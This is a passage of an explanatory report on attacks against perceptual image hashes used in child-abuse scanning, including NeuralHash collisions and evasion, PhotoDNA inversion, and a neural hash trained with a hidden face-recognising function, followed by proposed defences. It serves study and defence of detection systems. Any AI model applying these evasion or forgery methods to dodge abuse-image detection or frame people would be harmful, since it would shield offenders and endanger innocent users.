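Ygvar's complaint is a good reason not to count the second hash as proven protection, but it isn't a reason to think the second hash made matters worse for innocent users. The second hash could only remove matches, so even if it had rejected nothing, the reviewers would have seen the same pictures as without it.

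### Dwyer's CLIP test as a stand-in

Nobody outside Apple could run the second hash, so some people looked to Brad Dwyer's experiment with CLIP. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* presented it as one way Apple's check might work. Dwyer had suggested on Roboflow's blog that Apple use a network like CLIP to check whether a picture was computer-generated or showed abuse.

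Those questions would make it a different kind of check. Asking whether a picture is computer-generated might catch the grey square, but probably not Athalye's cat, which is a real photograph with small changes. Asking whether a picture shows abuse means judging the content of unfamiliar pictures, which Apple had stressed its system did not do.

The test also covered only one pair of pictures, and no victim would have kept the grey one. It compared each picture with a list of words, not with the other picture. The ten words that best fitted the beagle all scored between 0.241 and 0.251, so "dog", at 0.248, was barely ahead of "carlos". To work as a second hash, CLIP would have to compare the forged picture with the listed one and accept the match if they were similar enough. Its usefulness would depend on the share of forged pictures it wrongly accepted, which can't be measured from one pair.

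CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker could compute gradients through CLIP and NeuralHash together. Dwyer expected fooling both to be much harder, which is plausible, but he did not try it.

### Passing the reviewers

Apple's reviewers would have looked at the low-resolution copies and decided whether they showed child sexual abuse. If they did not, the reviewers would have left the account alone and passed the case to engineers. Apple planned no automatic reports. This would have been very strong protection for someone whose account was flagged over 30 pictures of kittens, since no honest reviewer would report them.

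Mayer was most concerned about a picture that matches a listed hash and also looks like possible abuse material to a reviewer. He gave no example in the interview, but legal pornography is the obvious candidate, because an adult might willingly keep it and a reviewer may be unable to judge a young adult's age from a small copy. The attack is usually difficult because the same picture must be acceptable to the victim and alarming to the reviewer, and legal pornography can be both.

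Reviewers could not have cleared such a picture by comparing it with the listed image, because Apple did not hold the originals. Apple wrote that reviewers would confirm "one thing only", that the copies showed abuse. The second hash was meant to detect that a picture was not the listed one, so the two safeguards provided less of a double check against this attack than they appear to. If the second hash failed, the decision would depend on a reviewer's judgement of age.

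NCMEC holds originals and could have compared them with the picture after receiving a report. But Apple's procedure was to disable the account when it sent the report. Even if NCMEC had spotted the mistake, the victim could have lost access to the account in the meantime, and a stranger would have looked at private sexual pictures.

Apple also considered dishonest or coerced reviewers. As a safeguard, reviewers could report only accounts that had passed the threshold, which they did not control. Forged pictures weaken that safeguard, because an accomplice could use them to push a chosen person over the threshold. The plot would still need an insider, a listed hash and pictures that also passed the second hash, which was secret.

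### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the system could skip the hardest steps, finding a victim and making the pictures look natural, by uploading forged pictures to their own accounts. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley told Motherboard that forged matches could do nothing more than "annoy Apple's response team" until Apple filtered them out.

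If a reviewer needs one minute per account, reviewing ten thousand fake accounts a day would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. Apple could afford that, but the work would delay the review of genuine cases. Rescorla thought human review would probably prevent false reports to the police but would not cope well with a very large number of cases.

The second hash would have been the filter Weaver had in mind. If it worked, the forged pictures would never reach a person, and flooding would only use some of Apple's computing time. If it didn't, Apple might have had to ignore accounts that kept producing false matches. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that offenders could then produce false matches deliberately so that Apple would ignore them.

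One critic quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* feared that the police could also use false matches by sending somebody more than 30 colliding pictures, then demanding the person's photos from Apple. But passing the threshold would have let Apple decrypt only the vouchers of matching photos, which would have contained small copies of the pictures the police had sent. Apple already had copies of photos stored in iCloud, as Rescorla noted, so a collision would have given the police little that they could not demand anyway.

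### Evasion and the iCloud switch

Evasion does not harm innocent people directly, but it affects whether the system was worth its risks to them. Rescorla was not sure that Apple had any countermeasure. Apple did not address evasion in its reply to the collision. The second hash could not help, because it would check only pictures that NeuralHash had already matched.

He answered that evasion hardly mattered, since offenders could switch off iCloud Photos. The design assumed that people would not try hard to avoid it. He qualified this in Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning*, because a skilled person could alter images before passing them on, which would protect careless recipients who left iCloud Photos on. An update to NeuralHash might catch some of those images later, but Apple could not update it often.

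The argument also counts against the system, because if anyone determined to avoid detection could do so by turning off iCloud Photos, the scan would mainly catch careless offenders, while the risk of forgery would fall on everyone who kept using the service. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many offenders are careless, which nobody had measured for Apple's design. The argument also applies only where scanning is optional. If a messaging service scanned every picture, users could not turn scanning off, and altering a picture would be one of the few ways left to avoid a match.

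Rescorla therefore asked whether Apple needed a perceptual hash at all. A cryptographic hash would miss every copy that an app had resized or compressed, but it would catch almost as many images if nearly all those that existing systems flag are exact copies of known files. He had no figures on the share of exact copies and suggested that someone find out. Forging a match against a cryptographic hash would be practically impossible, so Apple could do without the second hash and the human inspection.

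### What nobody could test

Apple never switched the system on, so outsiders could measure only the part of the framing attack that used public code. Struppek and colleagues could count forced matches under NeuralHash, but they didn't have the real list of hashes or the second hash function.

Apple never disclosed how small the copies in the vouchers would be, how many of an account's matches the second hash had to confirm, or how many a reviewer had to confirm before reporting the account. Its published false-match tests covered unaltered photographs. It published no trial in which reviewers judged legal pictures chosen to mislead them, the case that worried Mayer most.

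Apple could have tested the second hash against forgery without revealing how it worked. Its engineers could have created several thousand NeuralHash collisions and published the share that also passed the second hash, but Apple released no such figure.

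## Later attacks on NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, 2021 to 2023

Outsiders could use the extracted network to study more than forced collisions. Struppek and colleagues used it to measure how easily a listed picture could be made to stop matching and how much a hash reveals about its picture. A working copy of PhotoDNA, which companies were already using, became public the same year, and researchers began asking the same questions about it.

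### How little change it takes to lose a match

Using NeuralHash's weights, Struppek and colleagues changed the hashes of all 10,000 ImageNet pictures they tried. The altered pictures had an average SSIM of 0.9999 with the originals, compared with 0.965 for the pictures they had forced to collide. On average, the largest change to any value in a picture was at most about one brightness step out of 255. In a more restricted test, they changed the hashes of 98% of the pictures by altering about 22 of the 129,600 pixels in each.

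An attempt counted as a success if it changed even one bit of the hash. Apple's published protocol required exact matches, so the 100% figure is a rate of complete evasion. The smallest image changes might still fail in practice, because ordinary picture files store brightness in whole steps, and saving the file could round the changes away.

A system that accepts near matches would still match a picture after one bit of its hash changed. Struppek and colleagues therefore repeated the test, requiring more and more bits to change, up to more than half. They succeeded with every picture at every level, and the average SSIM was still 0.96 at the highest level.

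No workable threshold would have caught the altered pictures. If the bits were random and the list had 12.1 million hashes, like NCMEC's, Apple could have tolerated at most 13 differing bits before accidental matches exceeded its assumed worst case of one photo in a million. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 48 bits, so a threshold loose enough to catch the altered pictures would match almost everything.

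Changing an image's hash with ordinary edits requires no access to the model's weights. Struppek and colleagues applied common edits to all 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set and found that rotating an image by one degree changed more than 5% of its hash bits on average, or about five of the 96. Exact matching would miss most such copies, but a system that tolerated 13 wrong bits would probably match most of them.

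This gives some figures for the "moderate" miss rate that Forsyth had reported to Apple without numbers. His argument that such misses mattered little is reasonable when they are accidental and scattered, but much weaker when someone deliberately alters a whole collection, because every picture in it can then fail to match.

### What 96 bits reveal about a picture

Struppek and colleagues tested whether a photo's NeuralHash could reveal anything about its subject, even though the hash discards nearly all the information in the photo. They trained a small neural network on only the hashes of 732,000 ImageNet pictures from 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. Given the hash of a new picture, the network predicted the correct class 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

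| Task, from the hash alone | Network | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the class out of 1,000 | 4.34% | 0.1% |
| Include the right class in ten guesses | 17.75% | 1% |
| Name the broad category out of 85 | 8.76% | 1.18% |

Some classes leaked far more information than others. One of the trained networks recognised 52% of the pictures of websites, but this was the best result among 1,000 classes, so it is a poor guide to a typical photo.

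A single hash therefore gives an observer a poor guess at a picture's category. Struppek and colleagues were more worried about many hashes from one person. If someone had 500 pictures in one of the 85 broad categories, a network with the average success rate would classify about 44 of them correctly, compared with about six for random guessing. The observer would still be wrong about most of the pictures but could see what the person photographs.

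Few people could have exploited this in Apple's design, because the vouchers would have kept the hashes encrypted except for matching photos in accounts above the threshold. Leakage matters more if the phone sends every hash to the company. *Squint Hard Enough*, a 2023 USENIX Security paper on PhotoDNA and PDQ by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, calls this arrangement edge hashing and cites a Microsoft system as an example.

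### A hash that changes in a straight line

Except for the ordinary edits, these attacks used NeuralHash's weights. In 2022 two researchers at MIT, Jagdeep Bhatia and Kevin Meng, studied what an attacker could do with only the ability to hash pictures. They reported in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* that the function is approximately linear.

A function is linear if blending two inputs gives the same blend of their outputs. A computer blends two pictures by averaging them pixel by pixel. It can also blend the totals that determine a hash's bits, though not the bits themselves. If NeuralHash were exactly linear up to its last step, a blend of 75% picture A and 25% picture B would have totals equal to 75% of A's plus 25% of B's.

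Here is how that would look with four bits, where a negative total gives 0 and any other gives 1:

| Share of A in the blend | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Total 4 | Hash | Bits shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1111 | 4 |
| 75% | 2.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1011 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1001 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | −2.75 | −1.75 | 0.25 | 1001 | 2 |
| 0% | 1 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 1000 | 1 |

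Bits that match in A's and B's hashes never change, and each bit that differs flips exactly once, at a point that depends on the sizes of the two totals. If the flips are spread out along the way, the hash moves steadily from A's to B's, one bit at a time.

Bhatia and Meng tested NeuralHash by fading one picture into another, hashing each stage, and counting how many bits each blend shared with the two originals. In their view, an ideal hash would share about half its bits with either picture through the middle of the fade, because a blend of a French horn and a church is neither one, and would match an original fully only near the ends. Instead, agreement with the first picture fell and agreement with the second rose in nearly straight lines. The pattern held when they averaged over a large set of pairs, with narrow margins of error.

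No perceptual hash could meet their ideal, because a useful hash cannot stay the same under every small change. A hash that tolerates small edits must change gradually to some extent. The regularity is the more serious finding, because it lets an attacker predict hashes.

An attacker who has hashed a few hundred pictures can roughly predict the hash of any mixture of them without knowing the weights. The attacker can then search only among mixtures, a vastly smaller space than all possible pictures, knowing roughly which changes lead towards a given hash. Bhatia and Meng used this for three attacks.

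The evasion attack changed the hash in all 10,000 trials, with an average SSIM of 0.981. A few of the altered pictures scored below 0.7, which would mean visible damage.

Attempts to force a match were less successful, and Bhatia and Meng found no exact match for any of their 150 target hashes. For each target, they searched among mixtures of 250 pictures, and their best results agreed with the target on about 77 of the 96 bits on average. The search tried roughly 1,100 mixtures per target, and the best of 1,100 random hashes would agree on about 64 bits. Chance doesn't explain the other 13, so the attack exploited the structure of the hash, but a picture with 19 wrong bits would not have matched under Apple's protocol.

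In the third attack, Bhatia and Meng used a picture's hash and the hashes of 500 labelled pictures to predict which of ten classes the picture belonged to. Their accuracy was above the 10% expected from random guessing, especially for classes with clear subjects and little clutter. As a fix, they proposed running the finished hash through SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, which brought accuracy back to about 10%.

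Bhatia and Meng argued that researchers generally accept gradient attacks as unavoidable in neural networks, but that successful black-box attacks are evidence of a flaw in NeuralHash itself. This distinction mattered little in practice for the 2021 version, because anyone could already get its weights. It could matter for the newer Mac version that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found, since outsiders did not have its weights. Bhatia and Meng's paper came out before that version, so it does not show whether the newer version is also nearly linear.

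### How PhotoDNA became public

PhotoDNA had stayed on company servers and under confidentiality agreements for more than a decade. According to Prokos and colleagues, somebody extracted a compiled copy from forensic software in 2020, and it appeared on GitHub in 2021. Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* places the leak around the time of the NeuralHash collisions. A compiled library computes hashes but doesn't reveal the formula in readable form, so at first researchers could only attack it as a black box.

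Neal Krawetz, who created the picture analysis service FotoForensics and regularly reported abuse images to NCMEC, published a description of PhotoDNA's formula. According to OSnews' *one bad apple*, he reverse-engineered PhotoDNA after NCMEC refused to countersign a confidentiality agreement. Prokos and colleagues date the description to September 2021.

In their summary, PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to a grey square of 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into a six-by-six grid of overlapping blocks. In each block it measures how brightness changes from pixel to pixel and adds up the changes separately for left, right, up and down. That gives four numbers for each of the 36 blocks, or 144 in all. Farid's teaching example also had 36 blocks but recorded only one number for each.

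Microsoft had not published an official copy of PhotoDNA, so researchers had to judge whether the leaked one was genuine. Prokos and colleagues thought it was, because it behaved like a perceptual hash and matched Farid's outline. Stronger evidence came later from Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who also used leaked code. After discussing their findings with Microsoft, they wrote that their PhotoDNA results were accurate for the version in use.

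### Rough pictures rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes

Microsoft described a PhotoDNA hash as "not reversible" and said that nobody could use one to recreate an image. Krawetz claimed in 2021 that he could extract useful imagery from the hashes, but he did not publish full details. Athalye, who had written the NeuralHash collision program, then publicly demonstrated this kind of extraction.

His program, Ribosome, is a neural network that turns the 144 numbers into a 100-by-100-pixel image. He trained it on ordinary pictures paired with their hashes from the leaked library. It could recover rough body shapes and faces. He called the results thumbnail-quality. He had chosen most of the published examples for their quality, so he added five picked at random to show the average.

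The network uses patterns from its training images to fill in details missing from the hash. PhotoDNA discards colour, so any colour in a reconstruction is a guess. A network trained only on celebrity portraits tended to produce faces whatever the original image showed. A face in a reconstruction may therefore have the right position and outline but someone else's features.

Even a rough outline matters when the hash comes from an abuse image. NCMEC and companies share hashes on the understanding that they are not pictures. Prokos and colleagues warned that anyone who obtained a list might learn things about the victims, or in the worst case identify them. Athalye's results mean that a leaked list would reveal more than Microsoft had claimed, though they don't show that a reconstruction could identify anybody.

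A 2019 study carried out with Microsoft had concluded that PhotoDNA resisted attempts to classify pictures from their hashes. Athalye's reconstructions are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because someone who can see the outline of a person can often tell what kind of picture it is.

Hash size helps explain the difference from NeuralHash. PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits, 12 times as many as NeuralHash's 96, and Struppek and colleagues had expected it to leak more for that reason. However, a short hash does not guarantee protection against inversion. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) later reported inversion attacks on four hashes, including NeuralHash and PDQ, using consumer-grade hardware.

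### Forced matches in PhotoDNA and PDQ

Prokos and colleagues, including Matthew Green, studied whether someone could give an innocent picture the same hash as a listed one when the hash function did not use a neural network. PhotoDNA and PDQ lacked the ready-made gradients that had made NeuralHash easy to attack. The researchers treated each hash function as a black box and estimated the gradient from how the output changed when they made small random changes to the picture. They needed the target's hash but not the target picture.

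The researchers first had to choose thresholds, because Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's threshold secret. They hashed 157 clearly different photographs and compared every pair. The smallest distance was 1,809 under PhotoDNA, measured as the sum of the differences between the two hashes' 144 numbers, and 92 bits under PDQ. They therefore counted distances below 1,800 for PhotoDNA and below 90 for PDQ as matches.

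Those thresholds are loose. The 157 photographs form only 12,246 pairs, so finding no false matches among them shows only that the false-match rate is below about one in 4,000, with 95% confidence. If PDQ's 256 bits were random, a threshold of 90 would match an average innocent picture with about 14 entries on a list of 12.1 million. A real service would need a much stricter threshold, which would make it harder to force a match.

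The attacks on 30 randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet pictures gave these results:

| | PhotoDNA | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Forced matches below the chosen threshold | 17 of 30, or 25 to 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Closest match reported | distance 342 | identical hash |
| Time | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |

The paper gives two success counts for PhotoDNA, one in its main account and a higher one in its comparison of several versions of the attack. The attack often worked by either count, but the gap is large for a test of 30 pairs.

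The closer matches matter more for a service with a strict matching threshold. A distance of 342 means the 144 numbers differed by only 2.4 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the picture was only slightly degraded. PDQ was harder to attack. The researchers could make PDQ hashes identical only by adding heavy visible noise, and even at the generous threshold, PDQ pictures needed changes nearly twice as large as PhotoDNA pictures did. A person might refuse to save such a picture, and a reviewer might notice that something was wrong with it.

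Prokos and colleagues also tested evasion of PhotoDNA. In one example, they altered a photograph of a boat until its hash was more than 4,000 away from the original's, over twice their threshold. The boat was still easy to recognise.

### Why human review offers less protection under encryption

Apple's defenders had argued that human reviewers would dismiss an innocent picture before anyone reported its owner. Prokos and colleagues objected that this misses the purpose of end-to-end encryption, which is to keep the provider from seeing the content. If a false match sends a private picture to a reviewer, the harm occurs before the reviewer decides anything.

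They described an attacker who wants to know who is passing a picture around. The attacker alters a political image, for example, so that its hash matches that of a listed image, then posts it anonymously and waits for people to forward it. Anyone who sees the resulting alerts can identify the people who sent it. The attacker would need access to those alerts, perhaps as a dishonest provider or through an employee. That is plausible, because US prosecutors charged Twitter employees in 2019 with spying on critics of Saudi Arabia.

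This objection applies fully to a messaging service that reports a single match, but only partly to Apple's 2021 plan, which had a match threshold and covered photos that Apple could already read.

### Whether learning made hashes weaker

The results appear to favour the older designs. An attacker with NeuralHash's weights could force an exact match, and Struppek and colleagues did so with about 91% of their pictures. Prokos and colleagues needed hours per picture to get near-matches in PhotoDNA. They also trained a neural network based on NeuralHash's design to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then attacked the imitation, but none of the resulting pictures matched under the real hashes. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had also found that collisions rarely carried over between neural and hand-made hashes.

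Prokos and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA without its formula. They called the function non-differentiable, meaning that an attacker could not compute gradients through it directly. But in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a formula that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test pictures, and found that the function was differentiable and made up of linear pieces.

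Using PhotoDNA's formula, researchers produced exact collisions and evaded matches with success rates at or close to 100%, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft confirmed at least some of these attacks affect the version in service. Much of PhotoDNA's apparent advantage had therefore come from outsiders not knowing its formula.

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) disagrees with most of this literature. It tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against evasion and inversion attacks and found all three significantly robust, which it attributed partly to random variation in the hashes. Its evasion attack was black-box and designed to use few queries, so the finding is relevant to someone probing a company's server but is not a reason to expect a hash to resist an attacker who has its formula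 or weights.

The neural hashes that Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer tested recognised slightly altered copies much more often than the hand-made ones did. Together, the experiments suggest that an attacker can use a neural network's gradients as soon as its weights leak, but must first reverse-engineer a hand-made hash. After that, both designs failed, and PhotoDNA's longer output revealed more about the picture.

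### A second purpose hidden in the weights

The developer of a learned hash can train it to perform a hidden second function, a weakness that a simple formula does not share. In 2023 Jain and colleagues, who had studied evasion two years earlier, trained a perceptual hash that recognised copies of listed pictures and could also secretly recognise a face.

Contrastive training makes this possible because developers choose which images to pair. A developer who also paired different photographs of one person could teach the network to give that person's pictures similar hashes. If a listed picture had a similar hash, new photographs of the person could match it.

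Apple's protections covered the list of hashes but not how Apple trained the network. Requiring two organisations to submit each hash would not help if the developer had trained the network to give a genuine abuse image the same hash as a dissident's face, because both organisations would submit that hash in good faith.

Access to the software gives only limited help in finding a hidden function like this. Researchers can follow PhotoDNA's steps and see that each one measures changes in brightness, but they cannot tell from NeuralHash's weights whether it has learned to recognise a particular person's face. Hashing millions of ordinary photographs would reveal nothing unusual unless they happened to include that person. Jain and colleagues built their own hash, so their work is not evidence that NeuralHash has a hidden function. It does weaken Apple's assurance that researchers could verify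 what NeuralHash does, since they could confirm which network a phone was running without discovering everything it had learned to recognise.

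## Attempts to build a hash that resists attack, 2022 to 2026

Designers of a stronger hash have two conflicting aims. A change too small for people to notice should neither stop a listed picture from matching nor make an innocent picture match. A function that gave every picture the same hash would be impossible to evade, but it would flag everything. A cryptographic hash would almost never flag an innocent picture, but any change to a listed picture, however small, would stop it from matching.

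The two aims would be compatible if the function measured similarity as people see it, since nobody can turn a picture of a beagle into a grey square without people noticing. Neural networks measure similarity differently, and faint noise can change a descriptor a lot. Most defences measure the size of a change by how much the pixel values move, which also matches human judgement poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it can change values along a black-and-white edge by 255 brightness steps.

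### A cryptographic hash on top of NeuralHash

In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng proposed fixing NeuralHash by running its 96-bit output through SHA-256. Two pictures with equal NeuralHashes still match, but a one-bit difference produces an unrelated string. When they again faded one picture into another, the blends' hashes shared about half their bits with either original's, as random strings would, except near the start and end of the fade. Their search for near-collisions did little better than chance.

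The extra step rules out near matching, because a hash with one wrong bit now looks the same as a hash with 48. Apple's protocol already required exact matches, so Apple would have lost nothing here by adding the step.

Bhatia and Meng did not try to stop evasion and wrote that their evasion attack would work just as well. An attacker with a listed picture can still force a collision by computing the picture's 96 bits before the SHA-256 step and aiming for those, as Athalye's program did. An attacker with only a leaked SHA-256 string has no bits to aim for. The step would therefore make a leaked list less useful, but it would not stop a collector of abuse images from forging matches.

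### Training on attacked pictures

In *adversarial training*, developers search for a small edit that changes a picture's hash, adjust the network's weights so that the edited picture keeps its original hash, and repeat this with new pictures. *DINOHash* (2025), a workshop paper on recognising AI-generated images, applies the method to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network from Meta. Struppek, who had led the study of attacks on NeuralHash, co-wrote the paper.

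Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, later attacked eight hashes, including DINOHash and NeuralHash. They evaded both in 100% of attempts when they had the weights, but without them they evaded DINOHash in 15.6% of attempts and NeuralHash in 35.2%. The two hashes differ in more than their training, so the gap may have other causes. Adversarial training also trains a network to resist only the kinds of attack its developers ran, and doesn't guarantee that it will resist stronger ones.

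### Proving how far a hash can move

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe as the first perceptual hash with a proof of robustness. They trained networks to imitate existing hashes such as PhotoDNA and PDQ. During training, a program calculated the farthest that any permitted change to the pixels could move each hash, and the training reduced that distance. The training also penalised the networks when the hashes of different pictures could come too close together.

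The program passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a picture has two pixels, both 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network computes their sum, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and their difference, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. It then subtracts the difference from the sum. The program therefore puts the output between 0.6 and 1.4.

The real output is twice the second pixel, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The program's range is wider because it treats the sum and the difference as varying separately. If any output within 0.3 of the starting value of 1 counted as a match, no attack could succeed, but the program could not prove it. Yang and colleagues therefore had to train networks whose calculated ranges stay narrow, which is a stricter requirement than resisting attacks.

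Researchers compared three ways of training a network to imitate PhotoDNA on everyday photographs. Their proof covers changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel value, but the attacks could make larger changes, up to about 9 steps for evasion and 26 for forced matches.

| Training | Pictures proven safe from evasion | Evasion attacks that worked | Forced matches that worked | Training time |
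|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 89.24% | 89.75% | 1.2 hours |
| Adversarial | 0.01% | 68.80% | 21.73% | 6.5 hours |
| CertPHash | 100% | 1.01% | 18.69% | 5.9 hours |

CertPHash was far better against evasion, but only slightly better than adversarial training against forced matches. Forced matches succeeded 18.69% of the time, so an attacker who wanted 30 forged pictures would have to start with about 160, which could still be practical. The equivalent number for NeuralHash in Struppek and colleagues' test was about 33. Yang and colleagues also stopped each attack after 100 steps, while the attacks on NeuralHash had taken about 1,190 on average, so an attacker who ran more steps would probably do better.

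The 100% figure means that the hash stays within a distance of 1,800, the loose PhotoDNA threshold that Prokos and colleagues had used. At a stricter threshold, the same calculated ranges would prove less. The pictures were also only 64 pixels square, which gives an attacker 12,288 values to adjust, compared with 388,800 in NeuralHash.

Proving that nobody can force a match was harder. Yang and colleagues worked backwards from each hash to a region containing all the pictures that could produce a similar hash, then checked whether the regions for different pictures overlapped. This took too much computation for the larger network, so they used a four-layer network and small images of handwritten digits. At PDQ's threshold of 90 bits, 95.41% of the images passed. The search covered only pictures within 96 brightness steps of each original, so it does not rule out a forgery that differs more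 from the original.

### Later tests of CertPHash

A hash may resist evasion because it no longer tells pictures apart. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured how evenly CertPHash's bits split pictures between 0 and 1. A bit scores 1 if it is 0 for half of all pictures and 1 for the other half, and 0 if it is the same for every picture. PDQ averaged 1.00 over 1,000 photographs, and two versions of CertPHash trained to imitate PDQ averaged 0.50 and 0.43.

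With an average of 0.50, two unrelated pictures can differ in at most 64 of the 256 bits on average, compared with 128 for PDQ. That is well below the 90-bit limit for a match, so most pairs of unrelated pictures would match. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the PDQ version matched 100% of unrelated pairs and the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9%. At the 5.9% rate, an average innocent photo would have about 700,000 matches in a list of 12.1 million hashes.

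Yang and colleagues had reported false-match rates near zero under most settings, but they used the threshold that best separated their test pictures, whereas an operator has to fix one in advance. The two critical papers share several authors, who were proposing rival defences, so an independent test would be useful.

Sun and colleagues also evaded both versions of CertPHash about 94% of the time by making larger changes than the proof covers, so this result doesn't contradict the proof.

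### Making weak bits harder to flip

Jiang and colleagues proposed a simpler defence for pHash and PDQ, which record whether each wave pattern in a picture is stronger than the median. A few patterns hold most of a picture's strength, and many of the others lie so close to the median that a faint change can flip their bits. RD-PHash mixes the strengths together before comparing them with the median. Here is an example with four patterns, where each new number is half of a sum in which the old ones appear with plus or minus signs:

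| | Strengths | Median | Distances from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | 12, 2, −2, 1 | 1.5 | 10.5, 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 |
| After mixing | 6.5, −3.5, 7.5, −6.5 | 1.5 | 5, 5, 6, 8 |

The squares of the strengths add up to 153 in both rows, so mixing redistributes strength without adding any. The smallest distance rises from 0.5 to 5, so an attacker no longer has an easy bit to flip.

The real version uses a random matrix, takes fewer than ten lines of code and needs no training. It cut the number of bits an attacker could flip by up to 71%, even when the attacker knew the matrix. It comes with no proof, and Jiang and colleagues tested it only against attacks that flip any bits they can, not against forced matches, which are harder to produce. NeuralHash would probably gain little, because its own matrix already mixes the descriptor's numbers.

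### Comparing noisy copies

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed DualShield, a defence that can be added to an existing hash without retraining it. The system adds random noise to both the listed picture and the uploaded one, hashes them, and repeats this many times. It counts the pictures as a match if most of the noisy pairs match. If nearly every noisy pair matches, a small change to the upload cannot reverse the result, because most noisy copies of the changed upload would be pictures that the system could also have produced from the original upload.

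This gives a formula for the largest change that provably cannot cause a miss:

R = σ × z(p)

σ is the spread of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy pairs that match, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. R is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values. When σ is 0.1, R is 0.13 for a p of 90% and 0.31 for a p of 99.9%.

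Seven of the eight hashes that Sun and colleagues tested reached the same average R, 0.2993, and NeuralHash reached 0.2987. This suggests that the limit depended more on the amount of noise and the number of comparisons than on the hashes. One of the seven was the version of CertPHash that matched every pair, so a guarantee against evasion means little without a false-match rate. The guarantee also covers only small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an R of 0.3 spread evenly over a 360-by-360-pixel colour picture changes each value by about an eighth of a brightness step.

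DualShield also changes each listed picture slightly before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match more firmly. Together, the two measures cut the evasion rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system from 98.6% to 11.8%, averaged over the eight hashes and three sizes of change. For NeuralHash the rate fell from 100% to 20.6%, but NeuralHash then missed 7.7% of copies with ordinary edits such as cropping, where it had missed none before. The changes to published pictures were visible for some hashes.

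This part of the defence suits an artist who wants to find stolen work. It cannot protect lists of abuse images, because the unaltered pictures are already circulating. With noise alone, 43.8% of the evasion attacks still succeeded. Using noise would also require child safety organisations to hash many noisy copies of every listed picture, and Apple's exact-match protocol had no way to count the votes. Sun and colleagues left forced-match attacks to future work, and outsiders have had little time to test DualShield.

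### Combining several hashes

An operator with two hashes can require a match on both or accept a match on either. Suppose each hash misses 10% of altered copies and falsely matches one picture in a million, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Altered copies missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| One hash | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Both must match | 19% | 1 in a trillion |
| Either may match | 1% | about 2 in a million |

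If a system requires two hashes to match, as Apple planned with its second hash, a forger has to fool both, but someone evading the system has to fool only one. The reverse is true if a match on either hash is enough. Combining hashes lets an operator choose which attack to make harder, but does not remove the trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting evasion.

Errors that attackers cause may not be independent either. Sun and colleagues cite work on image changes that carry over from one perceptual hash to another, which would weaken the rule that accepts a match from either hash. Pairing a neural hash with a hand-designed one, as Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer advised, should help most against forged matches.

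Adding or replacing a hash also requires a new list. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that an operator may be unable to move an existing database to a new hash. Nobody can compute the new hash from the old one, so someone who lawfully holds the original pictures has to hash them again.

### Keeping the function off the phone

A company could keep the function secret by hashing pictures on its own servers, but it could not then scan them before encryption. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) explain in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* that end-to-end encryption rules out matching on the server.

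*Media Integrity and Authentication* lists measures for companies that put the hash function on phones anyway. They can disguise the code, change the function from time to time, or run it in a secure enclave, a part of the chip whose workings the phone's owner cannot read. Disguising the code had already failed to protect NeuralHash. A function in an enclave would be harder for both attackers and independent researchers to examine.

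### Letting the public check the list

Even a perfect hash would not prevent misuse of the list. Scheffler and colleagues designed cryptographic additions to systems like Apple's that would let outsiders check parts of the process while keeping the list secret. Outside groups could certify that they had approved the list. The operator could prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it, which might reassure people who feared that a government had added a protest poster. Users would eventually learn if the system had falsely matched one of their photos.

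These checks depend on the groups that approve the list, which could make mistakes or collude. They also work on hashes, so proving that a poster's hash is not on the list does not prevent someone from altering a copy of the poster so that it matches. Telling users about false matches would help more with forgery, because victims would find out, though only afterwards.

### Proofs that left out the context

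Apple's cryptographers had proved that their matching protocol met its stated guarantees, but the proof covered only the steps from a finished list to the matches. In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (USENIX Security, 2026), Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk used Apple's plan to test a method for examining what lies outside such a proof.

The method starts with an imaginary trusted party, which cryptographers use to define what a protocol guarantees. The designers then describe the software that gives this party information and the human decisions surrounding that software. Nothing forces the software to behave correctly, and the decisions may have no correct answer to check against. The designers must trace every piece of data to its origin and ask what happens if the software or the people don't behave as described.

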